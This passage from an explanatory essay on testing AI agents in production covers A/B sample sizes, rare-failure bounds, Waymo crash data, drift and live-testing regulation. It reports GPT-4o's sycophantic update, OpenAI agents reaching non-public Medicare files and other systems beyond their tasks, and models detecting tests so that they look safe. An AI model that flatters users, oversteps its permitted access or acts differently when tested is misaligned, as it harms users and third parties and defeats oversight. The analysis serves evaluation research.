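
Another option is to give the agent a separate copy of whatever it needs to change. *AURA* (2026) describes agents that look for faults in large recommender systems and suggest fixes. They can read the company's data but can't alter it, and they write code only in an isolated copy of the project. A named person is responsible for every change that goes live. A copy of the shop's database would work similarly, but it would gradually go out of date and couldn't include outside systems such as the courier's.

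The agent can also work on real requests if a person approves each action first. Lonkar suggests that this or a shadow test may suit agents that change records better than a live canary would. Approval produces evidence, such as the share of proposed refunds that staff accept unchanged. But staff who approve hundreds of correct refunds may stop reading them. The shop can measure this by occasionally inserting a wrong refund and counting how often staff catch it.

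Once the agent acts alone, the team can limit the damage by capping the size of a refund or the number of tool calls. These caps matter because restoring the old version, even within a minute, doesn't reverse what the new one has already done, such as sending an email. Lonkar therefore recommends identifying irreversible actions before the release and controlling them more strictly than the rest.

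### How many conversations an A/B test needs

The number depends mostly on how small a change the team wants to detect. For two resolution rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of conversations in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (the power). For a fall from 70% to 68%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4276 ÷ 0.0004, or about 8,400 conversations in each group.

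| Fall from a 70% resolution rate | Conversations in each group | Time at 1,000 a day in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 350 | Under a day |
| 5 points | 1,400 | A day and a half |
| 2 points | 8,400 | Eight and a half days |
| 1 point | 33,000 | Just over a month |
| Half a point | 132,000 | More than four months |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many conversations. The shop would run its test for two full weeks so that each day of the week counts equally, then wait another week to see who wrote again. A business with 50 conversations a day would need almost a year to detect a two-point fall.

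The canary is far less sensitive. With 200 conversations on the new version and 3,800 on the old one, the shop could reliably detect only a fall of at least nine or ten points, even if it knew every outcome immediately.

The formula also assumes that conversations are independent. The shop should assign customers, not conversations, to a version, so that nobody switches between agents halfway through a problem. But one angry customer may then add four unresolved conversations to the same group, and these provide less evidence than four from different people. If customers write twice on average and results from the same customer have a correlation of 0.3, the test needs about 30% more conversations, or 10,900 in each group.

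A team that checks the results every day and stops as soon as they become significant is more likely to find a difference that isn't real. If the two versions are really the same, checking ten times during the test gives about a 19% chance of a "significant" result at some point, instead of the intended 5%. Some statistical methods allow for repeated checks but need a larger sample. Lonkar recommends using one of these or fixing simple stopping limits before the test, such as ending it after a certain number of wrong refunds.

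### Failures that should almost never happen

Some failures are so serious that the team needs to know they are extremely rare. Suppose the shop wants to show that its agent gives one customer's address to another in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no leaks in 300,000 conversations. So if the shop sees no leaks in 300,000 conversations, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

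If there are no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Lonkar ran 3,000 simulations of a method for approving updates, and it never approved a harmful one, so the upper limit on its rate of harmful approvals is about 1 in 1,000. The shop's agent handles 2,000 conversations a day, so it would need 150 days without a leak to bring the upper limit on its leak rate down to about 1 in 100,000 conversations.

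Even a good agent can easily fail this test. An agent that leaks an address in 1 in 200,000 conversations has a leak rate of half the limit, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 conversations without a leak. After one leak, the shop would need about 474,000 conversations in total to support the same claim.

The team also has to notice the failures. If its LLM judge catches only half of all leaks, 300,000 conversations with no detected leak rule out only rates above 2 in 100,000. And if a leak happens only when two customers write at the same moment, a quiet month provides little evidence about how often leaks will happen on the busiest shopping day of the year.

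### What self-driving cars show about rare failures

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies this kind of calculation to self-driving cars. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car has no higher death rate than human drivers, a company would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

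That figure is a minimum, because real cars will have some fatal crashes. The table gives their results for three questions and three outcomes.

| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if there are no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
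| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Smaller improvements over human drivers take more miles to prove. If self-driving cars had 5% fewer deaths, proving it would take 215 billion miles of driving. The researchers conclude that test driving alone can't prove a car safe before its release, and that companies also need simulations, pilot projects and rules that change as evidence comes in.

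In a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher objects that this calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Nobody would build a car without taking precautions, so the researcher thinks it makes more sense to ask how much the driving adds to the existing evidence. But the researcher accepts that strong safety claims are still hard to prove this way, and that the conclusion depends heavily on the earlier evidence.

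Suppose the shop's agent leaks addresses either once in a million conversations or once in 10,000. If earlier tests made the lower rate 90% likely, 20,000 conversations without a leak would raise that to about 98.5%. If earlier tests made it 50% likely, the same 20,000 conversations would raise that to only about 88%.

Ten years after the RAND report, Waymo has driven enough miles to answer some of the report's questions. The company runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and by the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, where human drivers in the same areas would have had about 58. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less common. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

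Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes alone. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even with no deaths, Waymo would fall just short of 95% confidence that its fatality rate is lower.

Waymo's crash figures also combine every version of its software. This makes the results more precise, but they are an average across versions, and the newest could be better or worse. Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough before it goes on the road, using a documented argument called a safety case. It then uses the crash data to check that process.

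*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides some independent confirmation. It found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Self-driving companies had to report even trivial contact, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported, so comparing the raw totals would have been very unfair to Waymo.

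To make the comparison fair, the researchers narrowed 1,692 records from several companies to 977 incidents by removing duplicates, then excluded cases such as crashes on private land. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged about 22% serious enough to count. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. They say this method can't keep up as the number of cars grows.

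Other companies don't publish comparable mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the current data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. AI chatbots and agents have a similar problem. If a company publishes 19 incidents without saying how many tasks its agents completed, readers can't calculate a failure rate.

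### Setting a pass mark

A team can compare a new version with the old one, with people doing the same job, or with a fixed limit. These comparisons can give different answers, so the team should choose before seeing the results.

The most common live test compares the new version with the old one. Suppose the shop runs a small test in which the old agent resolves 70% of 500 conversations and the new one resolves 66% of another 500. The difference isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show the two are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 9.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.8, so the test was too small to tell a harmless change from a large drop in the resolution rate.

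The same mistake can occur in automatic release rules. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a product from the software company FlowX.AI that gives a new version about 10% of traffic, then moves everyone to it if the live measures "hold or improve". If "hold" means only no significant decline, a small canary will let through many bad versions. The shop's canary would miss a real fall of five points about two-thirds of the time.

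A non-inferiority test deals with this by requiring evidence that the new version isn't much worse. The team first decides how large a loss it would accept, say two points. The new version passes only if the whole confidence interval lies above −2 points. If the two versions are really equally good, the shop needs about 8,200 conversations in each group for an 80% chance of passing. If the new version is really one point better, about 3,600 are enough.

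Five releases in a row could each lose 1.5 points and still pass the test, leaving the agent 7.5 points worse than at the start. Lonkar therefore compares each new release with a fixed earlier version on the abilities the team wants to protect, and requires a separate test whenever the team replaces that version.

A human baseline depends on which drivers it includes and where they drive. Waymo's main comparison is with all drivers in the area, including drunk and distracted ones. On the kinds of street Waymo uses, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Comparing a San Francisco fleet with Phoenix drivers would therefore make it look more than three times as dangerous as comparing it with San Francisco drivers.

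Comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers can also mislead if they count crashes instead of crashed cars. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but two cars have crashed. A driverless car that drives 100 miles and then hits someone else's car has one crash in 100 miles, so it looks twice as dangerous as the human drivers. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed cars in both cases, which makes both rates in this example one per 100 miles.

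The shop would have similar trouble judging its own staff's performance. Staff mostly handle requests that the agent couldn't, so a low resolution rate might only mean that their cases are harder. To compare them fairly, the shop could send a random sample of new requests straight to staff. The human baseline can also change. For example, American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

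A fixed limit suits failures, such as leaking addresses, that would be unacceptable no matter how often people or the old version caused them. It doesn't depend on a comparison that may be flawed, but for rare failures, checking that the system meets the limit can require more conversations than the shop will ever have.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A team can do everything in the right order and still release a bad version. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company withdrew it within days.

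OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several signals, such as correctness and safety, and adjusting the models towards answers that score well. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

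Before the release, OpenAI put the model through offline tests, safety tests, trials by expert staff and a small A/B test. The offline results generally looked good. The A/B test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred and how much they used the product, and users seemed to like the new version. However, some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

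OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but its release process included no test for it. Nobody had asked the testers to look for it either, and some were more worried about a change in tone. The company gave more weight to its good metrics than to the testers' vague concerns, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday and watched the early reactions over the weekend. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. That night the company changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the problem quickly, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

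The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns but was overruled after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The doubts sound more definite in this summary than in OpenAI's account. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results override the testers.

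Users did like the new version, at least at first, and the A/B test probably measured that accurately. But OpenAI had relied partly on thumbs ratings both to train the model and to judge it, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well. A larger test would only have made the company more certain that people liked it.

A longer test might have helped. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may enjoy hearing that their plan is brilliant and regret it a month later, after the test has ended.

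A comparison with the previous version also can't reveal a fault that both versions share. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that one of the first warning signs came in March, before this update, when company leaders received puzzling emails from people who had been having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. If the older version already flattered people too much, an A/B test would have measured only how much worse the new one was, while a fixed limit on sycophancy would have applied to both.

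OpenAI said it would start testing for sycophancy before each release, and would block a launch based on testers' judgement even if the A/B results looked good. It also considered letting volunteers try some models early. Giving testers a veto also has a drawback, because people are often wrong about which changes will work, as Bing's staff were about the longer advertising headlines. A sensible compromise is to delay the release until the team can measure what worries the testers, which in this case would have meant writing a sycophancy test.

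### When a result goes out of date

A live test measures one version of a system, with particular customers and connected software, during the weeks of the test. Any of these can change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that providers release new models, companies adjust their prompts, and the documents an AI system draws on change over time. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) warns that a version that passed on yesterday's workload may not handle today's.

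This gradual change is often called drift. The shop might start selling furniture, which brings harder questions about delivery and damage. Or its courier might rename a field in the tracking data, so the agent can no longer tell a delayed parcel from a lost one. The agent is the same in both cases, but its old A/B result no longer applies.

Monitoring can detect drift, but more slowly than people may expect. With 2,000 conversations a day and a true resolution rate of 70%, chance alone typically moves the daily figure by about one point. If the shop sets an alarm for a drop of three points, it will get a false alarm roughly once in two years. But after a real fall of two points, the alarm will take about a week to go off, plus the seven days needed to count each day's resolved requests. An alarm set at two points would go off sooner, but it would also give a false alarm about every six weeks.

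Running the same private test questions through the production system every day helps the team find the cause when an alarm goes off. If live results fall but the score on those questions doesn't, the requests or the customers have probably changed. If both fall, the cause is more likely to be the model, the servers or a connected tool. The team can also compare results with those of customers who still have the old version, because a fall that affects only the new version was probably caused by that version.

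A system that looks for unusual inputs can warn the team earlier, but Lonkar points out that it can give false alarms and miss subtle changes. The team should run a new test after a warning, but shouldn't assume the old result still holds just because there hasn't been one.

The team can predict some changes and retest before they cause trouble. In *AURA*, engineers treat prompts as part of the software and compare them with past results before upgrading a model. The shop could do the same, then repeat the canary and the A/B test. A new model needs all of these tests again, while a corrected spelling mistake probably needs only the offline test and a short canary.

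Frequent updates make rare failures harder to rule out. If the shop changes its agent every week, each version handles about 14,000 conversations. Even if none contains a leak, the shop can rule out only leak rates above about 1 in 4,700. It could combine the results of many versions, as Waymo does, but then it has to assume that the latest edit didn't introduce a leak.

The shop would do better to prevent its most serious failures with ordinary software. If the customer database releases only the logged-in customer's records, the agent can't reveal anyone else's address from it, whichever model the shop uses. The team still has to check that this restriction works, but it doesn't have to wait for another 300,000 conversations after every edit to a prompt.

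## Should AI systems have to show adequate performance in production?

Few laws would stop the invented shop from handing all its customers to an agent that had passed only an offline test. The argument for requiring more goes roughly like this:

1. What matters about an AI system is how well it works for the people who use it or feel its effects.
2. Tests in development don't establish this well enough.
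3. A live test can establish it, at an acceptable risk.
4. So developers should test a system in production, and it should perform adequately there, before anyone relies on it.

The second premise has good evidence behind it, because "adequate" refers to a level of performance, and performance levels usually carry over less well than rankings. When image classifiers were tested on new photographs, for example, their ranking stayed nearly the same but their scores fell. A clear lead in an offline test may therefore show which agent is best without showing that its performance is adequate.

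Parts of the argument have official support. NIST, in a commentary reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.3*, calls estimates of an AI system's performance "insufficient" without a deeper understanding of where people will use it. NIST also summarises what Rao and colleagues learned from workshops and published research: "Stakeholders across the AI ecosystem agree on the need for post-deployment monitoring". But requiring monitoring is a weaker demand than the argument's conclusion, because a company can monitor a system that everyone already relies on. Rao and colleagues add that monitoring methods are still at an early stage, which makes it harder to write a strict rule.

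### What the rules ask for

Under NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, organisations can use realistic tests in place of live ones. They should show that a system meets its performance criteria in "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)", then monitor it in production (MEASURE 2.4, as listed by myctrl.tools). NIST also suggests documenting how the test setting differs from the real one, according to EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*. A hospital could learn from such a record, for example, that the developer had tested only on clear scans. NIST leaves the organisation to decide whether the results are good enough to go ahead. NIST's *Manage* says the framework is being updated, so the wording may change.

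US federal agencies have less freedom. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office (OMB), directs them to follow minimum risk practices for "high-impact AI". In healthcare, that includes systems that affect diagnosis, treatment or access to publicly insured care. Before deployment, agencies must run tests that simulate the expected real-world outcomes, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. They must also monitor the system after deployment and have a plan to stop using it if it doesn't perform well enough. The memo's predecessor directed agencies to "Test the AI for performance in a real-world context", according to the National Law Review. That sounds closer to a live trial, though a realistic test could arguably have satisfied it too.

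The EU AI Act allows but doesn't require live tests before release, and it requires monitoring afterwards. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under *Article 60*, a developer who wants to test a high-risk system in real conditions before putting it on the market must first send a test plan to the national authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules that out. A test can last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by another six after notifying the authority and explaining why.

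In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended Article 60 of the EU AI Act to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. A new *Article 60a* lets member states allow live tests of AI in another group of products, including cars, aircraft and machinery.

The same regulation postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

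Article 72 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses that this remains a continuing duty after the amendments. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. The duty's start date is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists it as in force since August 2, 2026 for some regulated products. However, the EU has postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so a company could reasonably argue that the duty doesn't cover its product yet.

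The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already expects clinical evidence for the riskiest medical devices before they go on sale. On September 30, 2025, it asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance "in the real-world", including how to detect changes over time, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The FDA said the aim was to make sure these devices stay safe and effective after deployment, though the request creates no new duties. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the agency's approach began as a separate approval route for algorithms that keep learning and has moved towards oversight across a device's whole life.

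| Source | Before people rely on the system | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, voluntary | Accepts tests in conditions similar to live use | Recommends monitoring |
| OMB memo, for high-impact AI in federal agencies | Requires tests that simulate expected real-world outcomes | Requires monitoring and a plan to stop |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Permits live tests | Requires monitoring, with the start date in doubt for some products |
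| FDA request of 2025 | Adds no requirement | Asks how to measure live performance |

None of these texts requires all AI systems to pass a live trial before first use. Where they require live evidence, it is for systems that people are already using.

### Testing people who haven't agreed to it

A live test turns users into test subjects, and most companies don't ask for their consent first. But the EU requires consent for tests of high-risk systems. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, the developer must explain the aims of the test and any inconvenience it may cause, and people must then freely agree before taking part. They can leave at any time without giving a reason, and ask the developer to delete their data.

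For an ordinary product, defenders of live testing can reasonably reply that without a trial, the shop will probably give the new agent to all its customers at once, also without asking for their consent. A trial on 5% of customers exposes far fewer people to a bad version, and the shop finds out whether it was bad. This argument is weaker when the trial replaces something people could otherwise count on. For example, a patient who gets a chatbot instead of a nurse has a much stronger claim to be asked for consent.

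Testing only on people who consent can also make the results less accurate. Suppose an agent succeeds with 90% of the people who would volunteer for a trial and 70% of those who wouldn't. If 30% of people volunteer, the trial will show a 90% success rate, but the rate in full use will be only 76% (0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 70). A developer can reduce this error by recruiting people of different ages and backgrounds, but some will remain if willingness to try a new system is linked to success with it.

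In law enforcement, EU developers can test an AI system without people's consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on those people. Nobody can guarantee this in advance, because the purpose of the test is to find out how the system affects people.

Consent also doesn't protect people outside the test. An agent on trial with a willing customer might send a false complaint about a courier who never agreed to the test. Article 60 makes developers liable for damage they cause during a test, so the courier might get compensation. A developer could prevent some of this harm by limiting which outside people and systems the agent can reach.

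### Harm that nobody can undo

Fairly testing a dangerous action may do someone more harm than the result justifies. The EU therefore allows tests under Article 60 only if people can effectively reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This rule works well for a tool that ranks job applications if somebody checks the ranking before the job is filled. It works less well for a tool that rejects loan applications, because the applicant may already have lost the house by the time the bank reopens the case.

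The EU doesn't always require reversibility. Article 60a lists the parts of Article 60 that member states must include in their rules for testing cars, aircraft and machinery, and reversibility isn't among them. The omission makes sense because a car can't undo a wrong turn into traffic. Member states must still ensure a high level of protection for health and safety, but by other means, such as a trained driver who can take over.

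The best reply to this objection is that a developer can sometimes collect evidence from live use without letting the system act on its own, either by running a shadow test or by having a person approve each action first. The risk also differs between actions, so an agent might be ready to issue small refunds long before it is ready to delete accounts.

### Failures too rare to appear

A trial within the EU's time limit can reveal little about rare failures. Suppose a system handles 2,000 cases a day and its developer tests it on 5% of them for six months, or about 18,000 cases. If none ends in disaster, the developer can rule out only disaster rates above roughly 1 in 6,000, by the same 3/n rule that applied to the shop's address leaks. Extending the test to a year would improve this to about 1 in 12,000. Neither figure would be reassuring for a system that could kill someone.

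This is a decisive objection to any rule that treats a successful trial as proof of safety. A trial can still measure frequent outcomes, such as how many patients get the right advice. For rare disasters, the developer needs other evidence, such as deliberate attempts to make the system fail and checks on the software that limits what it can do. Monitoring after release can add cases over the years, especially if a regulator combines reports from many users of the same system.

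### Evidence that only release can give

If a system needed live evidence before release, and only release produced live evidence, no system could qualify. Under the definitions in the EU's AI Act, a temporary test in real conditions doesn't count as putting the system on the market if it meets the Act's requirements, so the developer can gather live evidence before the official release.

However, the first people to use a system in a live test must still rely on offline evidence. How strong that evidence should be depends on how many people take part and what could happen to them. A company can reasonably let five of its own staff try an agent after a few hundred offline tests, but it should have much better evidence before trying the agent on 5,000 customers.

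A small trial can also differ from full use. If an expert reviews every reply before the customer sees it, the trial measures the combined performance of the expert and the agent. To measure the agent alone, the developer has to record its original replies and count how often the expert corrected them.

### Adequate by whose measure?

Companies usually choose what their live tests measure, and they may choose engagement rather than benefit to users. A rule that only required good live results would have allowed the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, because it did well in OpenAI's A/B test.

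A regulator could make this harder by approving the outcome to be measured before the test starts. The EU already requires test plans to describe their objectives and method. A benefits office trying out a chatbot could commit to measuring how many claimants received the money they were owed, rather than how many stopped phoning. This would take longer, because someone would have to review a sample of cases by hand.

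Even a well-chosen outcome measure can mislead if the company can influence which cases count, for example by having its agent hand the hard ones to humans. A fair test would include every case that reached the agent, including those a human finished, and someone outside the company should be able to check the records.

### OpenAI's agents in other people's systems

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, part of the country's public health insurance system. Officials said it was working on a health research task (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). The agent reached both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI took months to disclose this, and *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious about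 the delay. Emails and texts later showed delays in Canberra too, according to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

In September OpenAI published reports of six safety incidents and began introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). These were the first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Later that month the company disclosed that more than 50 images from ChatGPT users had appeared online (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). Its agents had also accessed data from some US government websites (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*).

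Supporters of live testing can point out that whatever tests these agents had passed did not prevent the incidents. The internet contains far more websites, with more kinds of weakness, than any test set, so how an agent behaves towards them may become clear only when it encounters them.

Opponents of such a requirement can cite the same incidents. The Australian government hadn't agreed to take part in a trial, and nobody can undo an agent's access to non-public files. Production also gives useful evidence only if somebody is watching for the right things, and OpenAI learned very little from live use at first. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company rated two of the October cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

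A simple performance requirement might not have caught the Medicare case. If the agent finished its research, the task could have counted as a success both to the person who set it and under a rule that required agents to complete 95% of their tasks. Harm to outsiders needs to be measured and limited separately, because it can happen in a task that goes well for the user.

Some of the harm also came from testing. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a security incident affecting Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that arose in OpenAI's own internal evaluations. It makes no difference to a website's owner whether a customer or a test team is running the agent that breaks in. A rule that applies only after release would miss such cases. For agents, it would be better to apply the rule as soon as they can reach other people's systems, even during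 development.

### Putting the weight before release

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed rules that depend mostly on evidence from before release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a US law for the most advanced AI models that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and would place independent evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued for slower progress so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

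The dangers Amodei has in mind include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. A live trial is the wrong way to find out whether a model will help someone build a weapon, because a single failure could be catastrophic. The case for testing before release is therefore strongest for dangers like these.

Tests before release are also limited, because models can often detect them. A model that gives working instructions for an attack in a test has shown that it can do so, but a refusal may mean that the model is safe, that it detected the test, or that the testers did not find the right question. Failing a test is therefore a stronger reason to hold a model back than passing is to trust it. Replaying real conversations helps with ordinary misbehaviour, but some of OpenAI's forecasts were badly wrong.

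Amodei's plan also allows for evidence from live use. A company's own researchers often use a model for months before customers do, and evaluators inside the company could watch how it behaves on real work. The proposed wait applies to this internal use even if the model never goes on sale, so the plan covers cases that a rule about products would miss.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to the September essay by asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic is leading the race that Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. The November plan partly addresses this concern by proposing a law and outside testers. Live tests raise the same concern, since a company that designs, runs and reports its own A/B test is also judging itself.

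### First use, wider use or continued use

The argument's conclusion could mean that a system needs live evidence before anyone uses it, before many people use it, or to stay in use. These requirements would have very different effects.

An AI system that gives opinions on cases that would arrive anyway can be tested on those cases before anyone relies on it. For example, a hospital could run a scan-reading system alongside its radiologists for three months without showing them the results, then check how often the system agreed with the final diagnosis. Requiring such a trial is reasonable when mistakes are serious. It works less well for a chatbot, because the chatbot's replies change what the person says next.

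For chatbots and agents, a more practical rule would allow a small release on offline evidence and require good live results before a larger one. The main objection is that this would favour big companies. A business with 50 conversations a day could detect a ten-point fall in its resolution rate in about two weeks, but would take too long to detect a small one. A fair rule could let small businesses check for large failures themselves and rely on their supplier for more precise measurements, made by combining results from many customers. Each business would still need its own short test, because its policies and tools may differ from those of other customers.

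Requiring live evidence for continued use is the easiest version to justify, because the system is already running and producing results. The existing rules are closest to this version. But monitoring protects people only if a bad result leads to action. The OMB memo comes closest to what is needed, because it tells agencies to plan for stopping a system. A stronger rule would also set the performance limit in advance and name who must act when the system crosses it.

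Any of these rules must also specify which updates need new evidence. The EU's exemption for older systems ends when their design changes significantly, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its effects, as Anthropic found with a short instruction limiting the length of Claude's replies. Requiring a full trial for every edit would delay urgent repairs as well as risky changes. A regulator could instead let companies make small edits freely if they A/B test a random sample of those edits, much like the audits Schultzberg recommends.
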